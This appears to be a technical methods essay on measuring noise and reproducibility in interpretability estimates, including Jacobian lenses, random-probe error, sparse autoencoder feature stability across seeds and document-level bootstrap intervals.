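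### Correlations, directions and covariances

Correlations need a different conversion. If scores from the two halves correlate at $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the correlation between two full-size fits as $2r/(1+r)$, so 0.80 becomes 0.89. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) applies the formula to object representations, each averaged over eight views, by splitting the views into two sets of four. The paper then divides the correlation between two encoders by $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their corrected reliabilities, so that noise isn't mistaken for disagreement between them.

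The same correction works for comparing two corpora. If word distances from the Wikipedia and software fits correlate at 0.72, and the fits have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is $0.72/\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.8}\approx0.85$. The corrected correlation can exceed 1 when the reliabilities are poorly estimated.

The Spearman–Brown formula also works approximately for the cosine between two difference-of-means directions. If directions fitted on two halves of the text have a cosine of 0.80, two full-size fits should have a cosine of about 0.89, and each full-size fit should have a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.89}\approx0.94$ with the direction that unlimited text would give.

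A covariance matrix is an average of products, so its error also falls as $1/\sqrt n$, but it can start very high. For independent, normally distributed activations with a known mean, the relative squared error is

$$\frac{r+1}{n},\qquad r=\frac{(\text{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F^2},$$

where $r$ is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. If $r=100$, an error of 10% takes about 10,100 activations. Real activations usually need more. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so a million tokens from 1,000 documents contain far fewer than a million independent observations. Ostrow and colleagues also note that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

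Comparing estimates from two halves of the text can miss bias in a nonlinear function of an average. For example, the largest eigenvalue of an estimated covariance matrix is too high on average, especially in small samples. The bias is similar in both halves, so the difference between them doesn't reveal it.

### Repeating the split at several sample sizes

Refitting with, for example, 50, 100, 200 and 400 documents per half can expose this kind of bias, because the eigenvalue drifts downward as the sample grows. It also tests the $1/\sqrt n$ rule, which predicts that the distance between the halves should follow a straight line with slope $-1/2$ on logarithmic axes. A curve that levels off suggests something isn't averaging out, perhaps because the halves come from different parts of a sorted file or because the program reuses one set of random probes for every document.

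Many published curves instead compare small fits with the largest available fit, which makes the estimate look more stable than it is. The full fit is the midpoint of its two halves, so

$$J_A-J_{\text{full}}=\tfrac12(J_A-J_B).$$

The fit to each half of the text is exactly half as far from the full fit as from the other half's fit. A fit to $m$ of the $n$ documents has an expected squared distance of $V(1/m-1/n)$ from the full fit, compared with $V(1/m+1/n)$ if the two fits shared no text. The first expression is zero at $m=n$, however noisy the recipe is.

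*JLD* makes this kind of comparison for its image-encoder lens in its stability appendix. Lenses fitted on 10, 25 and 50 images had overlaps of 0.877, 0.916 and 0.963 with the lens fitted on all 100. Lenses fitted on two disjoint halves of the images, with two seeds per half, had overlaps of 0.935 to 0.963 with the full lens. Since each half supplied half of the full lens's images, lenses from opposite halves probably agree less well with each other than with the full lens.

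The two halves would overlap less with each other than with the full fit, but how much less is uncertain. For small rotations, the amount by which the overlap falls short of 1 is proportional to the squared distance between the fits. If a half shared its images, crops and probes with the full fit, an overlap of 0.963 with the full fit would imply an overlap of about 0.85 between the halves. The true overlap may be higher, because the small-rotation rule fits these data poorly. It implies a shortfall nine times as large for 10 images as for 50, but the reported shortfall is only 3.3 times as large.

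One likely reason is the cutoff at 64 directions, because the 64th and 65th have nearly equal sensitivities, each about 3% of the largest, and can easily swap. Such swaps barely change how much sensitivity the directions capture. The refits with fresh crops and probes each missed at most 0.35% of the sensitivity that the other captured.

Comparing the two halves of the image set measures fit noise, because all 100 images come from DIV2K, a single collection of natural images. The appendix presents the comparison as a test of whether the lens depends on the choice of image corpus, but no split of DIV2K could show whether medical scans, for example, would give a very different lens.

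*JLD* separates noise from image-specific structure more convincingly in a different experiment. It fits a lens to each of 125 images twice, with independent randomness, and uses the second fit to test the first. If the first fit reflected structure specific to its image, it should have captured more of the second fit's sensitivity than the general lens did. The general lens captured more for 103 of the 125 images, so most of what was distinctive about the one-image lenses was noise.

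### How quickly Jacobian lenses converge

In GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the error of the Jacobian lens falls as $1/\sqrt n$, as expected, with 128-token prompts from WikiText-2, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. The relative error at layer 4 is about four times that at layer 20, so layer 4 needs about 16 times as much text for the same precision.

Part of this gap may come from dividing the error by the size of the lens. As Ostrow and colleagues point out, the Jacobian gets closer to the identity matrix near the output, where few layers remain to change the activation. The identity part is the same in every context, so it makes the lens larger without adding noise. Suppose the rest of a late-layer lens is a fifth as large as the identity part. An error equal to 2% of the identity part is then 10% of the rest, which is the only part the fit had to estimate. Subtracting the identity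 before calculating relative errors makes the comparison between layers fairer.

A poor linear approximation limits what $J^*$ can read, but the fits still converge to $J^*$. The many nonlinear layers that follow an early layer are therefore not in themselves a reason to expect slower convergence, or a "bias floor" that more text can't lower. Suppose the later layers compute $x^2$, and $x$ is equally often $-1$ and $+1$. The slopes are $-2$ and $+2$, so their average is 0. With more text, the fitted slope converges to 0 at the usual rate, and so does the distance between the halves, even though the resulting lens is useless for reading $x$.

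Averaging over more text also doesn't make the average resemble the individual Jacobians. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of the individual Jacobians differed visibly from those of the average.

Some directions also converge much more slowly than others. Ostrow and colleagues define the context coherence $\rho_c$ of an input direction as the length of its average response divided by the average length of its responses. It is 1 when every context pushes the output the same way and close to 0 when the responses cancel. It follows that, after $n$ independent contexts, the relative error for that direction is at least

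$$\sqrt{\frac{1/\rho_c^2-1}{n}}.$$

With 100 contexts, this minimum is about 5% for a coherence of 0.9 and almost 100% for a coherence of 0.1. So a weak direction may be only noise even when the error for the whole matrix is small.

### Convergence and usefulness

A noisy lens can still be useful. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests lenses fitted on 1 to 1,000 prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it measures how well they perform, not how far apart the fits are. One measure is how often the lens finds a concept that the model has to compute but that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, such as "Mars" on the way to the answer "red". The other is how much the output changes when the researchers remove the lens's direction for that concept. Ten prompts were enough to beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more text improved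 the results modestly. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, whose author replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, also describes ten prompts of 128 tokens as enough for the lens to work well.

A lens fitted on ten prompts has ten times the error of one fitted on 1,000, by the $1/\sqrt n$ rule. That error may leave the top of a ranked word list unchanged but still be large enough to invalidate a claim about the angle between two lens vectors. A flat performance curve is therefore not enough to show that the geometry has settled.

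An estimate may also perform poorly for reasons unrelated to sampling noise. On GPT-2 small, a Jacobian lens fitted on 30 sequences is worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested. Refitting on 150 sequences should reduce the sampling error by more than half, yet the Jacobian lens is still worse at all 11 layers, often ranking the token thousands of places lower than the logit lens does. Too little text therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, although comparing lenses fitted on two disjoint sets of 75 sequences would have measured the noise directly.

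Excluding the opening tokens of each sequence makes a much larger difference. At early layers, the lens's typical rank for the correct token improves from about 8,300 with none excluded to about 400 with 32 excluded, though the logit lens still does better. Excluding tokens changes the recipe, so the improvement doesn't count as fit noise. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from excluding opening tokens.

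The GPT-2 result also conflicts less with the original paper than it might seem to. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as a feature because they designed it to find intermediate concepts. But on GPT-2 small, it also loses at predicting tokens up to five positions further ahead, which is a more serious problem because this test is closer to the lens's intended purpose.

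### Noise from random probes

Computing an exact lens takes $d$ backward passes per prompt, while random probes estimate the Jacobian $J$ with only a few. For each probe, the program draws a vector $c$ of $d$ independent standard normal values and runs one backward pass to get $J^\top c$. The product $c(J^\top c)^\top$ equals $J$ on average because the average of $cc^\top$ is the identity matrix. The estimate from a single probe is extremely noisy, with an expected squared error of $(d+1)\lVert J\rVert_F^2$.

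With $P$ independent probes on each of $n$ prompts, the relative squared error is

$$\frac{v}{n}+\frac{(d+1)(1+v)}{nP},\qquad v=\frac{V}{\lVert J^*\rVert_F^2}.$$

The first term is sampling noise and the second is seed noise. *JLD* proves a result of the same form for its own lens. Extra probes reduce only the seed noise, while extra prompts reduce both.

For the lens in *jspace-lenses*, with 32 probes on each of 1,000 prompts and $d=3{,}584$, the seed term is at least $3{,}585/32{,}000\approx0.11$ if the probes are independent and normally distributed, which is an error of about 33% of the lens's size. The same 32,000 passes could compute exact Jacobians for about nine prompts. The relative squared error would then be about $0.11v$, compared with at least $0.11(1+v)$ for the probes. The exact fit is always better by this measure, but its advantage is small when prompts vary greatly, and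 nine prompts may miss important kinds of text.

A 33% error damages readouts less than one might expect, because it is spread over thousands of directions. The probe noise in any one token's score is about $1/\sqrt{32{,}000}$, or 0.6%, of the largest score possible for vectors of those lengths.

*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) used 8 probes on each of 100 prompts from WikiText-103. With 800 probes in total, the error is at least as large as the lens in any model whose activations have 800 or more entries. Each refit used new probes on the same prompts, so differences between refits show seed noise. Mosafer scored how well lens readouts separated harmful from safe requests, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect separation. For the instruction-tuned SmolLM2-135M, the average over five seeds was 0.581, with a spread of 0.109. The reported bootstrap interval, 0.535 to 0.624,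 was much narrower, as expected because it leaves out variation between lens fits. For the tuned 360M model, the spread over three seeds was smaller, at 0.038.

In *JLD*, lenses fitted with two and four probes per crop had overlaps of 0.967 and 0.990 with the usual eight-probe lens. These overlaps may also be inflated by shared probes. If the smaller fits reused some of the eight probes, the two-probe overlap should fall short of 1 by about three times as much as the four-probe overlap. With fresh probes, it should fall short by only 1.7 times as much. The reported overlaps give a ratio of 3.3, which suggests that the fits shared probes.

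A researcher can separate seed noise from sampling noise by refitting the estimate on one half of the documents with new probes. If the estimates from the two halves are 0.10 apart and the two estimates from the same half are 0.06 apart, the part of the difference due to the documents is $\sqrt{0.10^2-0.06^2}=0.08$.

### Prompts with extreme Jacobians

The $1/\sqrt n$ rule assumes that $V$ is finite, and it works best when no single document dominates. Gurnee and colleagues report that individual Jacobians are sometimes so heavy-tailed that the method of averaging matters. Suppose 999 prompts each lie at a distance of 1 from the settled lens and one lies at a distance of 100. The ordinary prompts together contribute an error of about 0.03 to the average, while the extreme prompt alone contributes 0.10. If a sample contained no such prompt, its two halves would agree closely and understate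 the noise. If the tails are heavy enough to make the variance infinite, the error falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. At a tail exponent of 1.5, for example, it falls as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much text.

To check whether a few prompts dominate the average, one can record the norm of each prompt's Jacobian and refit without the largest few. One can also replace the mean with the median of each matrix entry across prompts. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues compared means and medians in five versions of the recipe and found fairly consistent performance, with a small advantage for the mean when the lens targeted the penultimate layer.

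The median reduces the influence of extreme prompts, but it estimates a different quantity from the mean. If an entry is 0 in four-fifths of prompts and 10 in the rest, its mean is 2 and its median is 0, and this gap remains however much text is used. The difference between a mean lens and a median lens therefore reflects both noise and the switch from mean to median. The median of a full sample also generally isn't the midpoint of the medians of its halves, so the half-distance rule is only approximate for medians.

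Gurnee and colleagues also considered excluding prompts whose Jacobian norm is more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean. This filter behaves differently at different sample sizes because an extreme prompt inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. With ten prompts, no norm can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, so a three-deviation filter never removes anything. A fixed norm cutoff, chosen on separate text before the sweep, applies the same rule at every sample size.

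## Refitting learned dictionaries

The arithmetic for averages works because any two fits would converge to the same value given unlimited text. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), however, can end at any of many dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well, so two seeds may still produce different dictionaries after billions of tokens.

### Why more text may not be enough

Suppose some activations lie in a plane, spread evenly around a circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every one of them, using at most two directions at a time with nonnegative weights. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives another dictionary that works equally well. Each new direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest original direction, although both dictionaries span the same plane. Training on more text doesn't help choose between them, because both score the same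 on the training objective.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the activations approaches the one trained on all of them as the text grows, provided four conditions hold. Both runs must have the same objective, the average loss on the sample must approach the average over the whole corpus, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of its entries. More text brings the sample's loss closer to the corpus's, but it can't make the best solution unique.

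More text reduces seed noise without removing it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 activations, using between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. They measured how often each feature (dictionary entry) reappeared when they changed the seed. The share of features that almost never reappeared fell early, then levelled off at about 8%. The share that almost always reappeared was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but increasingly slowly.

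### Matching the features of two fits

To isolate seed noise, a researcher trains several SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed, and then pairs up their features.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines which activations switch the feature on, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose match the encoder vectors of two SAEs one to one, then match the decoder vectors separately. They count a feature as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

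According to an earlier blog post from EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, a threshold of 0.7 excludes over 99% of the features whose two matchings disagree. The threshold is also far above chance, since in the 768 dimensions of a small model, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.15. But 0.7 is a lenient test of whether two features are the same direction, because it allows an angle of 46 degrees between them.

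One-to-one matching takes a lot of time and memory for large dictionaries. EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to match dictionaries with 131,000 features. A rule that takes less computation pairs each feature with its nearest counterpart, even if several features share the same one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules identify almost the same set of matched features, and Paulo and Belrose report a similar result.

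Other parts of the rule matter much more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) scored the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits, with and without a requirement on the encoder vectors. Ghosh and colleagues scored dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with and without a cosine threshold. They varied the amount of text instead of the seed and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens.

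| Dictionaries compared | Looser rule | Share | Stricter rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, different seeds (Jedryszek and Crook) | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | 48% | Same partner in both matchings, both cosines above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| 5 million and 500 million tokens (Ghosh and colleagues) | Same partner in both matchings | 67% | Both cosines also above 0.7 | 2.2% |
| 50 million and 500 million tokens (Ghosh and colleagues) | Same partner in both matchings | 83% | Both cosines also above 0.7 | 29% |

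Figures such as "83% of features recur" or "29% of features recur" therefore mean little without the matching rule. The Gemma figures may also be higher than they would be for independent seeds. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched features, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 possible positions, this would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights.

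A threshold can instead come from what the features do. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares the vectors that two matched features add to the same activations. The squared difference between them, as a share of the squared size of the first feature's contribution, is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If both features are active on the same tokens at the same strength, $r$ and $\rho$ are 1, and a decoder cosine of 0.7 gives a difference of 0.6. Getting the difference down to 0.25, the most that Li tolerates, takes a cosine of 0.875.

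Li also tested how matched features affect the output of two vision encoders. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. Depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs produced changes close enough to pass. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

### How much two seeds share

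Paulo and Belrose found the 42% agreement on Pythia 160M by comparing two SAEs with 32,768 features each, under their strict rule. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the output of one feedforward network, shared only about 30% of their features. The earlier EleutherAI post gives 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia comparison under the same rule, and neither source explains the difference.

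Training more SAEs produces partners for only some of the unmatched features. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of having a partner in each new run, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) would have none. So some features must be much more reproducible than others.

Paulo and Belrose also found that two SAEs trained from different seeds shared fewer features when the dictionary was larger or when more features could be active at once, and shared more after longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs that encourage sparsity with an L1 penalty on the feature activations shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

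The effect of dictionary size varies. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share that almost never reappeared fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of a Pythia model.

Paulo and Belrose used a different dataset for each model (the Pile for Pythia, OpenWebText for GPT-2 and RedPajama for Llama), so their study can't isolate the effect of the dataset. The low figure for Llama could come from the model, the text, the larger dictionary or some combination.

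Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report an average matched cosine of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M and argue that good recipes can make features consistent. This figure isn't directly comparable with a finding that 42% of features are shared, because it is an average, ignores the encoder vectors, and comes from a different layer and a dictionary half the size. They also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement across the same three runs, which inflates the score somewhat. Still, 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58, so most features had a recognisable counterpart. Agreement was much better for common features, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest.

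### A feature's chance of reappearing

Gerasimov and colleagues measure reproducibility separately for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. All the SAEs saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. For feature $i$ in one SAE, with decoder vector $e_i$, the estimated chance of reappearing is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a similar decoder vector:

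$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(e_i,e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The average of $\hat p_i$ over all features was about 0.75, which is also the share of features that a typical pair of seeds has in common under this rule. The rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder.

About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 8–10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Relatively few features were near the middle. Estimating how often an individual feature reappears takes many seeds. With only four other runs, a feature with an even chance of reappearing in each run would be missing from all four one time in 16, and would then look unstable.

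Unstable features also contributed less to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. The unstable group was then active about 1.6 times as often in total, but removing it still did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions than removing the stable group.

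Stable and unstable features also responded to different things. When a language model wrote explanations of what activates each feature, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable features.

### Subspaces that recur

Unstable features could be scattered at random, or they could be different ways of dividing up the same region, as in the circle example. Gerasimov and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that they share a region.

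They first trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors alone. A classifier trained on one seed's features worked almost as well on another's, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of roughly 0.7. Labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2, so unstable features from different seeds point into similar parts of the space.

They then took the leading $r$ directions among one seed's unstable features and found that these captured about as much of another seed's unstable features as that seed's own leading directions did. This agreement is less impressive when $r$ is large. The unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 in a 768-dimensional space, where a random 450-dimensional subspace would be expected to capture 59%. Agreement among the first few dozen directions is much harder to explain by chance.

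A synthetic experiment shows that features can be unstable across seeds when they share a region. The researchers created 100 true features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs trained on sums of these features recovered the other 80 with almost every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspace they spanned was much more similar across seeds than expected by chance. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

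### A penalty on large weights

If many solutions fit equally well, adding a preference to the training objective might make training converge to the same one from different seeds. Jedryszek and Crook tested this in a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop by penalising the squared size of the SAE's weights. They fixed the length of each decoder vector, so the penalty effectively applies only to the encoder.

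One study trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. Adding a penalty raised the share of live features that met the strict matching rule from under 2% to about 35%, but it also killed about 90% of the features. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, and 35% of those is about 600. Without the penalty, 2% of the full dictionary would be about 330. The number of shared features therefore seems to have grown far less than the percentage did.

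The penalty may have worked mainly by shrinking the dictionary, since smaller dictionaries often agree more even without a penalty. Testing this would require an SAE with about 1,700 features and no penalty. Jedryszek and Crook didn't train one, but they suspect it would learn similar features.

They also report that the penalty raised the success rate of steering from 6.3% to 13.0%. In steering, researchers add a feature's direction to the model's activations to change its output. These rates include only features for which a language model produced a valid explanation. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the penalised SAE. If the other 115 had all failed, the penalised SAE's success rate would have been 8.0%, which is hard to distinguish from 6.3% with samples this small.

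The penalty's effect on handwritten digits also depends on the measure. The penalty raised the strictly shared portion of the whole dictionary from 1.7% to 12.5%, but lowered the portion with a decoder cosine above 0.7 from 48% to 43%.

### Whether agreement means truth

High agreement between runs is easy to produce without learning anything about the model. If every run starts from the same weights, the results will tend to agree wherever training leaves those weights largely unchanged. A likely example is a study that matched features between layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them it had initialised every SAE in the collection with the same seed. Li cites a similar finding by other researchers, who traced the stability of archetypal SAEs, a variant designed to be stable, to the initialisation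 and the scoring metric.

A more restrictive training method can make SAEs agree more across seeds but fit the activations less accurately, because it can distort every fit in the same way. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, fewer than 1% of features were unstable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, compared with about 10% in a TopK SAE. With a similar number of active features, however, the L1 version explained 83% of the variance in the activations and the TopK version explained 89%.

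Conversely, dictionaries can disagree even when they have found the right features. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 entries on synthetic data that had 80 true features. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. Part of this gap arises because the first comparison uses only the best 80 entries, while the second uses all 160. Each dictionary had still found nearly all the true features, and the spare entries made the fits look less reliable than they were.

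### Artefacts or alternative descriptions

Researchers disagree about whether unstable features are artefacts of training that reveal nothing about the model, or valid descriptions that happen to differ from those learned with another seed. The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tends to treat them as suspect and recommends stability as "a practical faithfulness filter". The preprint's abstract instead stresses that they "are not merely failed or noisy latents".

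A control experiment in the same study gives one argument for filtering. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many features still received explanations that predicted their activity well. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. The control shows that stable features come largely from the model's training, but it doesn't show that a trained model's unstable features are artefacts.

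The small effect of removing unstable features is also weaker evidence than it looks. One unstable feature responded to words containing "cran", such as "cranberries". Even if the model does represent this pattern, removing the feature would barely change an average over all text.

Some unmatched features have good explanations. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the explanation predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something unrelated. The control with random weights limits how much one such example can show.

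Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence by building a dictionary from the features that reappeared most often across many SAEs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but some of its features had become less reproducible. This suggests that unstable directions are useful, since training would otherwise be unlikely to move features toward them.

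*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, found an average matched cosine of about 0.35 between seeds and describes the dictionaries as "different but equally valid decompositions". Similar reconstruction quality isn't enough to show that they are valid, because two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well even if both divide them in ways that the model never uses.

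The evidence supports treating unstable features as a group when making claims about geometry. The subspace they span recurs across seeds, so a researcher can reasonably report it as a property of the model's activations on that text. The angle between a single unstable feature and another concept will probably change with the seed, even if the feature is a valid description.

### Several seeds for every corpus

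Suppose two SAEs trained on Wikipedia with different seeds share only 42% of their features, while a Wikipedia SAE and a software SAE share 35%. A new seed alone then replaces 58% of the dictionary, so most of the 65% difference between the Wikipedia and software SAEs is seed noise.

Training SAEs with three seeds per corpus gives three pairs within each corpus and nine pairs across the two. All six runs should have different seeds. If the Wikipedia and software SAEs started from the same weights while the Wikipedia refits started from different ones, the two corpora could look more alike than two fits to the same corpus. Measuring all fit noise also requires new documents for each refit.

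Refitting with several seeds also helps to identify which features depend on the corpus. A feature that appears in nearly every Wikipedia fit and in no software fit is a good candidate. If a feature rarely reappears even across Wikipedia fits, its absence from the software fits doesn't show that it depends on the corpus.

With three seeds per corpus, the clearest sign that a feature from one Wikipedia fit is specific to Wikipedia is that it reappears in both of the other Wikipedia fits and in none of the three software fits. A feature with an even chance of reappearing in each fit would show this pattern one time in 32. If the dictionary contained 2,000 such features, about 60 would look specific to Wikipedia by chance. With five seeds per corpus, about four would.

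## Putting bootstrap intervals on a geometric estimate

Refitting on new documents shows fit noise directly, but a researcher often has only one sample of text. With the bootstrap, the researcher draws many samples of the same size from those documents, with replacement, and uses the variation between the resulting estimates to approximate the variation between real samples. This gives a range for any summary number, such as the angle between two concept vectors, whereas splitting the documents into two halves gives a single measure of noise.

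### Resampling whole documents

For a sample of $n$ documents, the procedure is:

1. Draw $n$ documents at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Rerun every step of the recipe that used the data, including any choice of direction, layer or threshold.
3. Recompute the statistic and record it.
4. Repeat these steps about 1,000 times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded values as a 95% interval.

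Researchers can easily skip part of the second step. Suppose someone tries 30 layers, reports the animal cluster at layer 14 because it is tightest there, and then bootstraps only layer 14. The interval does not account for the possibility that a different sample of documents would have led them to choose another layer.

How much the choice of layer adds to the uncertainty depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) looked for the layer at which a model's similarities between colour descriptions best match human colour perception. They repeated the search on five subsamples of 122 descriptions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was always the embedding layer. For Gemma-2-9B, the best layer averaged 4.4 with a standard deviation of 4.2, so an interval that held the layer fixed would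 miss this variation.

Items that belong together should also be resampled together. When Loyola and colleagues compare two languages, they resample colours and include each drawn colour's description in both languages. Contrasting prompts should likewise be resampled in pairs.

With 1,000 resamples, 25 values lie beyond each end of the interval, so the ends are fairly stable. More resamples would make them more stable but can't make up for a shortage of documents. If the recipe uses a seed, each resample should get a new one, or the interval will leave out most of the seed noise. Few researchers have the compute to train 1,000 sparse autoencoders, so a handful of full refits is the practical alternative.

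### A shortcut for averages

An average doesn't require running the model again. Drawing document $i$ three times has the same effect as giving it a weight of 3. If $S_i$ is the sum of the activations in document $i$, $n_i$ is its number of tokens and $w_i$ is the number of times it was drawn, the resampled mean is

$$\bar a^{*}=\frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i n_i}.$$

The researcher stores $S_i$ and $n_i$ once and changes only the weights for each bootstrap resample. For 1,000 documents and 4,096 dimensions, this is about 4 million numbers. The researcher must recompute any angle or eigenvector from the reweighted averages, because averaging the documents' individual angles gives a different quantity.

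A Jacobian lens takes much more storage. In 4,096 dimensions, the matrices from 1,000 prompts fill about 34 GB per layer at two bytes per entry. If the claim concerns only 20 token vectors, storing just those vectors for all 1,000 prompts takes about 0.16 GB per layer. Another option is to draw the bootstrap weights before the fit and keep one running sum per resample. This also works when the number of documents isn't known in advance, if each weight is drawn independently from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.

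### The cost of resampling tokens

Resampling tokens instead of documents makes intervals too narrow, because tokens from the same passage resemble each other. If each passage has $m$ tokens and the correlation between two tokens in a passage is $\rho$, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

For 128-token passages and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is $1+127\times0.05=7.35$. A token-level interval is too narrow by the square root of this, about 2.7, so an interval of ±0.010 should have been ±0.027. A supposed 95% interval would contain the settled value only about 53% of the time.

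Longer passages make the problem worse. With 2,048 tokens and the same correlation, token-level intervals are about ten times too narrow. The correlation also differs between directions in the same model. It is probably high for a direction that tracks the topic of a document, which changes little between sentences, and lower for one that tracks punctuation. So no single correction works for every angle or distance, but resampling whole documents avoids the need for one. If the recipe cuts each document into several passages, the bootstrap should draw all passages from the same document together.

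### Duplicated points

Drawing with replacement creates exact copies of some data points. These copies don't harm an average, but they can badly distort a measure of how points lie relative to one another.

Suppose a researcher treats 1,000 activations as a cloud of points and resamples them with replacement. About 63% of the points in the resample have at least one duplicate, so their nearest neighbour is at distance zero. A common estimate of the cloud's dimension uses the ratio of each point's second-nearest distance to its nearest distance, and duplicates make many of these ratios infinite or undefined. Loyola and colleagues exclude each point's match with itself from their nearest-neighbour measures, but in a resample the same rule has to exclude every copy of the point.

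Resampling can also change measures that don't use neighbours. With 500 points spread evenly over 500 directions, the estimated effective number of directions is about 250, which is too low because the sample is small. In a typical resample it falls to about 167. The percentile interval may therefore lie entirely below the original estimate.

Repeated words in a bootstrap resample also undo the correction in debiased CKA. The correction leaves out the $n$ comparisons of a word with itself, but a resample of $n$ words contains, on average, $n-1$ off-diagonal entries that compare a word with its own copy, so nearly all of the bias returns. For two unrelated sets of 1,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, debiased CKA is about 0 on the original vectors and about 0.80 on resampled ones.

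The remedy is to draw half of the items without replacement. For an average, fits to random halves vary around the full fit as much as the full fit is expected to vary around its settled value, so the spread needs no rescaling. A dimension estimate may still be lower on half the points, so the interval should be centered on the full estimate and use the spread of the half-sample values around their own mean, rather than the percentiles of those values.

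Resampling the fitting documents often avoids the problem. If the points are 1,000 fitted word vectors, resampling the documents changes the vectors slightly but still gives one vector per word.

### Flipped signs and changed order

An eigenvector may point in opposite directions in different resamples. If one of its coordinates is about 0.6 in half of the resamples and about −0.6 in the other half, the interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.6. This makes the coordinate look unknown, even though the line through the eigenvector hardly changes between resamples.

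An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so each resampled eigenvector should be reversed if its inner product with the one from the full fit is negative. A difference of means should keep its sign because that sign is meaningful.

The order of components causes a similar problem. Principal components with similar variances can switch order between resamples, so an interval for "the third component" may mix the third with the fourth. Matching each component to its counterpart in the full fit helps when the components are distinct. When their variances are nearly equal, they also rotate into each other, and only the subspace they span is stable enough for an interval. Sparse autoencoder features need matching too, and a feature with no good match in a refit should count as missing instead of contributing the angle of the closest feature.

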